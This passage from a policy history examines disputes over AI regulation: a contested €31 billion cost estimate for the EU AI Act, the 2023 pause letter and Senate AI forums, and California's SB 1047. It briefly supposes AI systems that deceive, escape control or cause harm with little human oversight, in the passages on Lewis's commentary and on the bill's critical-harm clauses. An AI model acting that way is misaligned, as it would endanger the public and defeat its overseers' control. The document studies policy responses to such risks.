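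CEPS also objected that few companies would pay the full 17 percent, because many already did some of the required work, such as checking that their systems were accurate. Renda and colleagues had assumed that existing practice would save the best-prepared industry half the cost and other industries less. Across the economy, the assumed saving rose from about 9 percent at first to 36 percent in 2025.

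This second objection matters much less than the first. Allowing for existing practice reduces the total from €31.3 billion to €24.2 billion. Counting only a tenth of AI systems then reduces it to €2.4 billion. Adding the cost of conformity assessments, which are missing from Mueller's total, raises it to €4.4 billion, about a seventh of the original estimate.

The Commission had made similar objections, and Mueller answered them in an email to the news site Tech Monitor. He called the 10 percent assumption arbitrary and said the high-risk sectors made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. He expected the share of regulated systems to grow, since many definitions were vague and regulators could add to the list.

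Mueller was right that the 10 percent was a guess. Renda and colleagues had written that the actual share "is unknown". Mueller's 35 percent was a worse guess, because the Act regulates particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, CEPS pointed out, only systems that assess students or decide who is admitted would count. Even at 35 percent, the cost would be about €11 billion, or €18 billion with conformity assessments, rather than €31 billion, before any allowance for work that companies already do.

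Mueller also argued that if companies already did the work, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". That does not follow, because a law can cost careful companies little and still force careless ones to improve. The Commission made a similar point when it told Tech Monitor that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will.

Mueller also thought there was no urgent need to regulate, because existing EU law already prohibited discrimination and legislators could respond if evidence showed that the law was inadequate. This argument applies ITIF's innovation principle to the EU and does not depend on the €31 billion estimate.

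Early that September, Mueller said the debate depended on what fraction of AI would count as high-risk, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). He was right, but his cost estimate assumed that all of it would. In December, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued in the center's *More Than Meets The AI* that the Act's definition of AI was so broad that it would cover a lot of ordinary software. This was a better criticism, because even if only a tenth of such a broad category were high-risk, that could still be a lot of systems. But they still wrote of "designated 'high-risk' sectors", more than two months after CEPS had explained that the Act designated uses, not sectors.

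### The small firm's bill

CEPS was less convincing about the €400,000. It said its researchers had given separate estimates of €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system and getting one product assessed, and €71,400 a year for maintaining compliance. It guessed that Mueller had added the €330,000 and the €71,400. But Renda and colleagues had added them too, and their study gives a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system. The underlying estimates came from one expert on medical software at Philips, and six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey considered them the most realistic.

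Mueller mistakenly applied the top of that range to a smaller company. His example was a small business, which Tech Monitor described as having up to 50 employees or a €10 million turnover. For a company with 50 employees, Renda and colleagues estimated a cost of €216,000 to €319,000. If such a company earns €1 million in profit, as Mueller's 40 percent implies, the first-year cost is between 22 and 32 percent of profits. In later years, maintaining the system would cost about 7 percent of profits.

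The Commission, by contrast, understated the cost. An official told Tech Monitor that most of these companies would have no additional costs because they already had quality management systems. Renda and colleagues had estimated that a 50-person company with such a system would still face first-year costs of €159,000 to €202,000. Most of the experts at their workshop also thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, so the actual cost could be higher.

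The burden on small companies was therefore the soundest part of Mueller's case. A large company can spread the cost of a quality management system over many products, while a start-up may have only one. Renda and colleagues had warned that the upfront cost could create "an entry barrier to the market".

### Who repeated the figures

The press converted the total into dollars. ITIF reposted one such story as *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021), and PYMNTS used the same figure in *EU's AI Law Will Have 'Chilling' $36B Impact, Study Says*. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) was hostile and told readers to look up the think tank's board members. That may be good advice, but it would not help readers find the error in the estimate, which came from multiplying 17 percent by the wrong amount.

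Others besides Mueller misread the 17 percent. A headline from DataGuidance, a legal news service, described it in a report on the Commission's study as the share of "total AI investment costs". ISACA's *The Potential Impact of the European Commission's Proposed AI Act on SMEs*, published in a journal for IT auditors, also applied it to all AI investment and arrived at €11.9 billion for 2025. Even on that reading, the result should have been €11.2 billion, which is 17 percent of the paper's €66 billion investment figure.

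Axel Voss, who negotiated on the Act for the main center-right group in the European Parliament, asked for a substitute assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). He did not name the center or give the €31 billion, but he cited the 35 percent, the €400,000 and the 40 percent of profits. He also wrote of "tallying up the gross value added of the sectors covered" by the high-risk label, which matches Tech Monitor's account of Mueller's email almost word for word. This distinctive wording suggests that he borrowed from Mueller, directly or through someone else. However, Voss gave the cost as "at least €400,000", while Mueller had given it as "up to €400,000".

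The misreading about sectors appeared in testimony to a U.S. House subcommittee in May 2025. Speaking for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Heather (2025), in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, criticized the Act for "labeling entire sectors as high-risk". The complaint was common by then, so he may have got it from another source.

The study's figures came up again in March 2026, when lawmakers in Brussels were debating whether to delay the Act. DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which dozens of trade associations signed, gave €319,000 as a small firm's initial cost. This was the correct figure to cite for a small firm, since it is the study's upper estimate for a company with 50 employees. The associations also cited a newer estimate of €600,000 from a German industry study and warned that small firms could lose 30 to 40 percent of their profits.

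A day later, DigitalEurope's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), published an article titled *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. She did not explain where the €31 billion came from. She repeated that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20 percent, and gave DigitalEurope's own estimate of the Act's cost as €3.3 billion a year. Over five years that is €16.5 billion, about half the figure in her headline.

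### The final Act and its delay

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Lawmakers had narrowed the definition of AI and exempted some systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Both changes moved toward what the center wanted. But lawmakers also added duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, with stricter ones for the most capable. The 2021 estimate did not cover these duties. Despite the campaign over compliance costs, the Act's preamble mentions problems of control among the dangers of such models.

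The center's criticism could have contributed to narrowing the definition, since the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, settled on a narrower one a year later. But Schyns (2023) noted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that critics recognized the narrower definition as Google's long-standing position. The US government had also complained to the Council about an "over-inclusive" definition.

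Companies were making the argument about small firms before the center published anything. Schyns obtained minutes showing that Microsoft's lobbyists discussed the Act's possible effect on start-ups with a senior Commission official on 9 July 2021, sixteen days before Mueller's report. By January 2023, members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 percent of these meetings, and academics, think tanks and research institutes for 13 percent. Most members did not have to report their meetings, so the actual number was probably higher.

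The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to appoint the authorities and assessment bodies, according to a Council of the EU document. Companies need standards to know what the law's general requirements mean in practice. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, had said that companies may need 6 to 12 months to implement one standard. About 35 were planned, most due in late 2025 or early 2026, and the article called for a delay of at least a year.

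Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The five years in Mueller's estimate therefore ended before the main high-risk rules applied. Companies had spent money on preparing, but they could not have spent anything close to €31 billion on complying with rules that were not yet in force.

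Lawmakers did not dismantle the Act. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, described the changes as mainly new deadlines and clearer powers for supervisors, with the risk-based approach intact. Lawmakers also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

Political pressure made the delay easier. In *Implementing the AI Act*, Meyers (2024) traced the Commission's new interest in simpler rules to influential reports on Europe's economic weakness by two former Italian prime ministers, Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. In *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, Meyer (2025) reported fears that the EU would give way to American companies and the Trump administration. *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital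 deregulation push* (2025), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, criticized the Commission for pursuing deregulation without rigorously analyzing its effects and for concentrating on "catching up".

The missing standards would probably have forced a delay even if Mueller had never published his estimate. The cost figures may have helped industry keep up the pressure during the final negotiations, but the Commission had proposed the delay four months before DigitalEurope's letter. Postponement is also an odd response to a €31 billion cost, since companies will still have to meet most of the same requirements later. If cost had been decisive, lawmakers would have had more reason to shorten the list of high-risk uses.

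## The pause letter and the Senate's AI forums, 2023 to 2024

Fear of an AI catastrophe entered mainstream American politics in about ten weeks, while European lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The institute also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 25,000 people had signed by the start of May, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no leading laboratory paused.

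Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May and asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old remark by Altman that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman discussed jobs in his reply. Altman said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world only after another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pressed the point.

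Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The innovation-policy institutes had begun to reply in April. They and like-minded analysts elsewhere made four claims, often in the same paper: that the risk was speculative, that nobody could enforce a pause, that global control would itself be dangerous, and that existing law was enough. A legislator could accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

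### A speculative risk

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), published on 1 May, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation applied its panic cycle to ChatGPT and similar systems. Grady and Castro compared the alarm with earlier fears of printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers had blamed novels for suicides, and in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed jazz for tooth decay. The report called the signatories of the pause letter "alarmists" and advised policymakers to "hit pause" on any law aimed at generative AI until the panic reached its final stage.

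They caught some errors. A *Vice* headline said that GPT would affect 80 percent of American workers' jobs, but the research behind it found that about 80 percent of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. They also corrected Senator Chris Murphy, who had claimed that ChatGPT decided to teach itself chemistry. But their own claim that such systems only "parrot" their data is hard to defend now that AI systems find new proofs in mathematics.

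Grady and Castro's advice on timing has a worse problem, because nobody can recognize the last stage of a panic until the fear has gone, and that stage may never arrive if the fear is justified. Legislators who followed the advice would act only once action seemed unnecessary. Not all of the earlier fears simply faded, either. Grady and Castro describe how the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records in 1942 and relented in return for royalties, which remedied part of the musicians' complaint.

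James Lewis of CSIS, a security think tank rather than an innovation-policy institute, was more dismissive. In the commentary that called AI the latest in a line of false alarms, he argued that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. His *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, which CSIS published after the EU passed its AI Act, compares fears about AI with the seventeenth-century belief in witchcraft, which many educated people also held. Yet Lewis acknowledged in the same piece that researchers were divided on whether AI could ever plan and deceive well enough to threaten humanity, which weakens the comparison. He also wrote that "humans are bad at predicting technological futures", but he was confident that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

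The best reply is that a speculative danger can still be real, as Lewis's own example shows. The atomic bomb was speculative when Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about it in 1939, and the United States used two six years later. Einstein's warning rested on recent experiments in nuclear fission, while those who warned about AI in 2023 had no comparably exact theory. Their case justified investigation but did not establish how likely extinction was. METR's findings on day-long tasks have since removed part of the uncertainty, leaving little doubt that AI systems can carry out long plans.

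### Enforcing a pause

Thierer responded to the letter on 7 April 2023 with *On “Pausing” AI*. He wrote that this technopanic was growing faster than any he had covered in 31 years, and he called Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes "quite insane". He described the letter too broadly, as asking for a pause in the "deployment and research" of giant AI systems. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 but left them free to sell existing ones.

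He also quoted the editors of Bloomberg Opinion, who saw little harm in a brief, partial moratorium if it drew attention to safety, but opposed it because they expected it to lead to broader opposition to progress. The worry was reasonable, since Yudkowsky had already written that the letter did not go far enough. Still, a government can set an end date for a pause, and the possibility of a worse policy later is a weak objection to a six-month pause.

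In June, Thierer (2023) made the practical argument in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that no major power would hold back while its rivals advanced. Governments were spending heavily to expand their computing power, and Britain had just set aside £900 million for AI computing, including a new supercomputer. Treaties had often failed to stop determined cheats. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. Even the safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Thierer cited, thought "Don't build powerful AI systems" was an unrealistic starting point for international talks.

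Thierer added that software is harder to control than uranium and that people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. That is true of much AI research, but not of the training runs that the letter covered. Training a model more powerful than GPT-4 in 2023 took thousands of specialized chips, which few companies could make, and large data centers to run them. The study itself describes the Biden administration's limits on sales of advanced chips to China, a policy that makes sense only if governments can control some of the supply. Thierer expected buyers to evade such limits as other sellers appeared.

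He was probably right about a permanent worldwide ban. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given ability, so a limit based on chips weakens over time. A six-month pause by a handful of American laboratories would have been much easier to enforce. Its value would have depended on how far ahead those laboratories were and what they would have learned during the pause.

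### The danger of global control

In his June study, Thierer also warned that a remedy could do more harm than the risk it was meant to address. He mainly criticized Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could make it easy for a few people to devastate civilization. Bostrom had listed five kinds of protection, including limits on dangerous information and materials. Thierer saw some merit in restricting materials, deterring wrongdoers and assessing risks more carefully, but he rejected the last kind, a system of surveillance and enforcement able to stop destructive acts in progress.

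Such a system would need real-time access to research everywhere, and Thierer doubted that the United Nations or anyone else could persuade every country to allow it. A body with that much power could suppress dissent as easily as dangerous research. It could also discourage scientists from working on technologies that reduce other risks. He feared that if the world failed to agree, countries would resort to sabotage, as the United States and Israel apparently did with Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment and spread to systems elsewhere. Such sabotage could start the kind of conflict that arms control is supposed to prevent.

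These are serious dangers, and advocates of global control need to address them. But neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement called for worldwide surveillance. Altman had said that AI would probably need a "global regulatory body". Such a body could inspect large data centers without watching every scientist, just as nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants without following every physicist. The objection would be much stronger if dangerous systems could one day run on cheap hardware, because inspectors would then have to look almost everywhere.

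As a modest alternative, Thierer proposed constant communication between governments and developers, informal international norms and narrow export controls. He allowed that "killer robots" might need some precautionary regulation, since their risks are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic in nature". He did not mention high probability, which was one of his 2022 conditions for strict controls. This suggests that he did not require a harm to meet every condition, and so leaves more room for precaution against an AI catastrophe than his general rhetoric does.

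### Existing law

In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, which R Street had published in April, Thierer (2023) argued that the United States could manage most AI risks with voluntary standards, backed by existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive products, and civil-rights laws cover biased decisions about jobs, credit and housing. People can sue over defective products, and insurers can demand safer practices before they provide cover. Thierer accepted that some rules set in advance "may eventually become more necessary", but he wanted government to try its existing powers first.

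Thierer's main case study was self-driving cars. In 2016 federal regulators considered requiring approval before anyone could sell one, on the model of aircraft certification. The Federal Aviation Administration had spent 200,000 hours over eight years certifying the Boeing 787. The Department of Transportation later chose voluntary guidance. Thierer welcomed this, arguing that human drivers kill so many people that delaying safer cars would lead to more deaths. The argument is persuasive if self-driving cars are safer, but regulators have no similar count of deaths to compare with the risks of releasing a general-purpose AI model.

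Existing law covers much of the harm that AI systems cause today. It works less well against a catastrophe, because most of the remedies on Thierer's list come after the damage, and no company could pay compensation for mass deaths. Thierer's example of a product recall involved more than 300,000 Teslas, which the company could fix with a software update. A developer can update a model that runs on its own servers in the same way, but it cannot recall stolen copies or copies it has published for anyone to download.

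In October 2023, President Biden used an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. This supports Thierer's view that old statutes can apply to new technology. But the reporting requirement depended on an executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

### The Senate forums

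Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI and announced a series of "Insight Forums". He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among Schumer's ten planned topics. After the first session, in September 2023, Schumer told reporters that participants had raised such scenarios and that "only government" could put in guardrails (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*).

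The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later published attendance lists for all nine forums. The lists have 174 entries, with some people appearing more than once. Five entries are for people from innovation-policy institutes, three of them from ITIF: Atkinson at the session on jobs, Castro at the one on privacy and liability, and the policy analyst Hodan Omaar at the one on long-term risk. TechFreedom and the Foundation for American Innovation had one each, and R Street had none. Tyler Cowen of the Mercatus Center also attended, but the senators listed him as a George Mason professor.

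Thierer also drew on his April study in a filing to the Commerce Department, *Comments of the R Street Institute*, and cited it in testimony to a House committee in March 2024 (Thierer 2024). In September 2023, he appeared on a Brookings panel with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (Brookings 2023).

The risk forum met on 6 December. Schumer set aside one hour for long-term risks and another for solutions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). The 17 participants included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The skeptics included Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had argued against the pause in April. Russell, MIRI and ITIF, who had all been on the 2015 panel in Washington, attended this time at the invitation of the Senate's leader.

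Bourgon warned in his written remarks that developers would soon be able to build systems that surpass humans, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023). Axios also reported a common complaint that talk of doomsday distracted from nearer risks or helped large companies entrench themselves. Schumer told reporters after the meeting that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than many experts who had spoken out about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

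### What ITIF told the senators

Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) began with the phrase "God-like AI", which Ian Hogarth had used in the *Financial Times*. She argued that such religious language paints scientists as arrogant and hides the benefits of their work. As a parallel, she described fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the earth.

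The criticism of the phrase is fair, although the case for worrying about AI does not depend on the phrase. The collider is a less helpful example than it looks. CERN, which runs it, had physicists review the danger before switching it on. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the earth with greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. No similar natural experiment exists for superintelligence, and the episode is a good precedent for assessing a feared catastrophe in advance.

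Omaar then departed from ITIF's position of four years earlier, when Castro and McLaughlin had dismissed the extinction warning as "nonsense". She wrote that experts disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that policymakers could not know which side was right, so they would have to "contend with the potential risks of AGI". She described how harm could come from accidents, misuse, or AI upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

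She proposed an institute modeled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, design tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan whom to notify. AI companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could send in information. The tests and the plan would be useful, but the institute would leave research on controlling AGI to others. A warning issued after a dangerous system already exists may also come too late. Unlike SETI, which can only search for aliens, governments can influence what AI companies build.

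### The roadmap of May 2024

The senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for Senate committees. They did not propose a pause or a licensing agency. Their largest request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI innovation. They named "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the dangers that had led them to form the group, but their recommendations were more cautious.

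| Concern | The senators' wording | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | "significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" | A better definition, estimates of its likelihood and risks, and a policy framework based on them |
| Biological weapons | AI "has the potential to increase the risk" | Committees to consider the advice of two national commissions |
| Powerful models in general | "short-, medium-, and long-term risks" | A framework for deciding when to require evaluation before release |
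| Jobs | "the potential for displacement of workers" | Retraining and a policy framework for displacement |
| Bias | "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" | Study of effects on different groups, and laws to fill any gaps |
| Privacy | "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" | Such a law |

The senators used the words "existential" and "catastrophic" only in an appendix, where they summarized the December forum and noted that participants "varied substantially" in their concern. They wrote more plainly about misuse than about loss of control, stating that AI could make bioweapons more dangerous but leaving AGI for committees to define and study. The new law they supported most firmly was on privacy, so discussion of catastrophe had not pushed present harms off the agenda.

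Even so, the senators took severe risks seriously in some of their requests. They asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with nuclear secrets. They also asked whether security mechanisms built into advanced chips were feasible, which implies that they did not accept Thierer's view that computing power is largely beyond control.

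Other parts of the roadmap match the institutes' positions. The senators wanted existing consumer-protection and civil-rights laws to apply to AI, and new rules where those laws left gaps. Thierer had argued for much the same sequence, but federal regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission, had also announced in April 2023 that their existing powers covered AI. The match is too general to show that R Street influenced the senators.

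Omaar has a somewhat better claim to influence. She had asked for an agreed definition of AGI five months before the senators did, and had put the idea to them in person. But the senators did not embrace her institute, and anyone who heard the experts at that forum disagree might have concluded that a definition was needed. On the pause, the institutes got the outcome they wanted, but the companies had already ignored the letter. The chief executives of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had also attended the first forum.

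## California's frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2025

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, while the four US senators were still preparing their roadmap. The bill proposed binding rules for the largest AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, described it as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. One of the bill's three sponsors was an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before.

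Legislators amended the bill at least nine times before passing it in late August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Some of the best-known complaints were about wording that the final version no longer contained.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. AEI's *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* estimated that the operations threshold was about five times the computing used for GPT-4 and twice that used for Google's Gemini Ultra. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, became responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

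The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; and other comparably serious harms. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

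Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full one on request.

Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to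 identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue over violations and seek damages. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million.

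### Objections to the text

Within two weeks of the bill's introduction, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation published *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024). It warned that a new state agency "could seemingly hold [developers] liable for a felony" if other people misused a model in ways its developers could not predict. Dean Ball, who was then at the Hoover Institution and joined the Mercatus Center later that year, made a similar claim in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* repeated the claim without a hedge. The article quoted Thierer, but the sentence about criminal penalties was the magazine's own.

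The claim had some basis in the early drafts. Under the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that a model would have no hazardous capability. Perjury generally means swearing to something one knows to be false, so an executive who lied on the certificate risked prosecution. The same draft treated a good-faith error as compliance if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. The penalties for breaking the bill's other rules were civil, and a developer was not criminally liable for a stranger's misuse of its model. In August, after comments from Anthropic, Wiener replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with a civil one, according to ITPro's *California’s AI bill is dead in the water*.

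ITIF's better argument was that developers had to decide on the certificate before training a model, when nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. The Assembly's privacy committee removed the certificate exemption in June.

R Street and TechFreedom joined six other organizations, including several industry groups, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 27 August. *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (R Street Institute, 2024) objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" and asked for laws that hold bad actors directly responsible. Like Thierer's reliance on existing law, that approach comes too late to prevent a mass-casualty attack, and it does not apply when a model causes harm that no user asked for.

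Ball had argued that a general-purpose tool cannot come with a guarantee against crime. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (Ball, 2024), he suggested that a phishing email to a wastewater plant might count under the bill. It almost certainly would not have, because the April draft required a cyberattack to cause $500 million in damage and to be significantly harder without the model. Ball also wrote of rogue models causing "tens of millions" in damage, though he had quoted the $500 million figure in February.

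Some developers release open models, which anyone can download and modify. Ball feared that the bill would make this nearly impossible at the frontier, and in April he had good reason. The definition of a shutdown then included copies on computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying the developer, and developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) assured programmers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". The final version covered only models under the developer's control.

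The same committee supported the bill but found a more serious problem. A developer remained responsible for modified copies of its model until someone fine-tuned one using almost a third of the computing power set as the threshold for original training. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The company said fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behavior with 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

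Legislators later changed the required standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which was easier to meet but still left companies that publish their models exposed to liability. Whether this was a flaw depends on how dangerous the models are. If training on a few hundred thousand tokens can remove the safeguards from a model that could help kill thousands of people, its developer should hesitate before publishing it.

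Thierer objected that the bill would give a new Frontier Model Division "sweeping powers". In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball gave a plausible account of how such an agency might take on new tasks. He imagined a scandal over AI in schools, with powerful groups demanding action and the agency's budget at risk. Its officials would have no authority over schools, but they would have expertise and a motive to help. By September, amendments had removed the division and put the attorney general in charge of enforcement (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A nine-member board remained, mainly to approve regulations, including changes to the computing thresholds.

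Five people from the Abundance Institute signed *Open Letter*, an online petition for a veto that Castro also signed. One of them, Neil Chilson, objected to the bill on safety grounds. He wrote that companies would avoid lawsuits by doing exactly what their competitors did, and that the resulting "AI Safety monoculture" would discourage better methods. The final text partly supported his argument, since courts could compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies. But a better protocol would also count in its developer's favor, and the most careless firms would improve by copying others.

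### Objections to the premise

The coalition that included R Street called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a model to cause mass casualties. This was true, but the bill was meant to prevent the first case. The coalition also cited research finding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. That finding has little to do with a person using a model to build a weapon, which was the example the coalition had just given in its letter.

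Ball dismissed the references to autonomous crime and escaping models as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". Thierer again wanted regulators to treat AI as "innocent until proven guilty" and to rely on actual evidence of harm, a standard that fails when the harm is irreparable.

The cyberattack clause looks less speculative now. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) described as unprecedented. Senior Trump administration officials had dismissed national-security risks from AI for months, but several then changed their position. The announcement concerned a capability, not an attack, but SB 1047 would have required developers to test for such capabilities.

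Supporters replied that the bill required little. The Assembly committee pointed out that developers already claimed to perform similar risk assessments, and that the state would not license models. Hinton called the bill a "very sensible approach" in a statement reprinted by Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Some wanted to leave the matter to Congress, but Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* (2024) argued that Congress had passed no law on it, so a state law only had to be better than none.

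Ball had also accused the bill of applying the precautionary principle to all AI development. That fairly described the certificate in the early drafts, which required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The final version was closer to the weak version of the principle in the Rio Declaration, since it required only reasonable care and allowed a company to release a model that carried some risk.

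### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill on 29 September. He argued that it could create "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

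Two of these reasons resemble the institutes' arguments. The institutes also preferred rules for particular uses, and Castro said the bill's safety measures lacked an evidence-based foundation. But those arguments were common, and nothing distinctive in the message's wording points to a think tank. Newsom's complaint about smaller models ran against the institutes' criticism. The February draft had also covered models that performed as well as those above the computing threshold. Ball objected that this would catch start-ups, and ITIF called a related clause "largely unintelligible". The bill that reached Newsom was narrower partly because legislators had responded to such criticism by removing the performance test and adding the $100 million minimum.

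Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that AI's risks needed to be addressed. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur," he wrote, and he disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve". He also suggested that California might need to act alone. Castro praised the veto in ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024) but called that suggestion "misguided" and asked Congress to block future state laws.

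Newsom faced pressure from much more powerful opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to CalMatters. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, reported that the start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had each sent an open letter with hundreds of start-ups. Eight members of California's congressional delegation wrote to the governor in August. When he announced the veto, the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

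Academics mattered too, especially Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Lovely noted in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the congressional letter and Pelosi both cited Li's article against the bill. Li also had a commercial interest in AI. Fortune (2024) reported that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Newsom chose her to help lead the group that would advise him on new rules.

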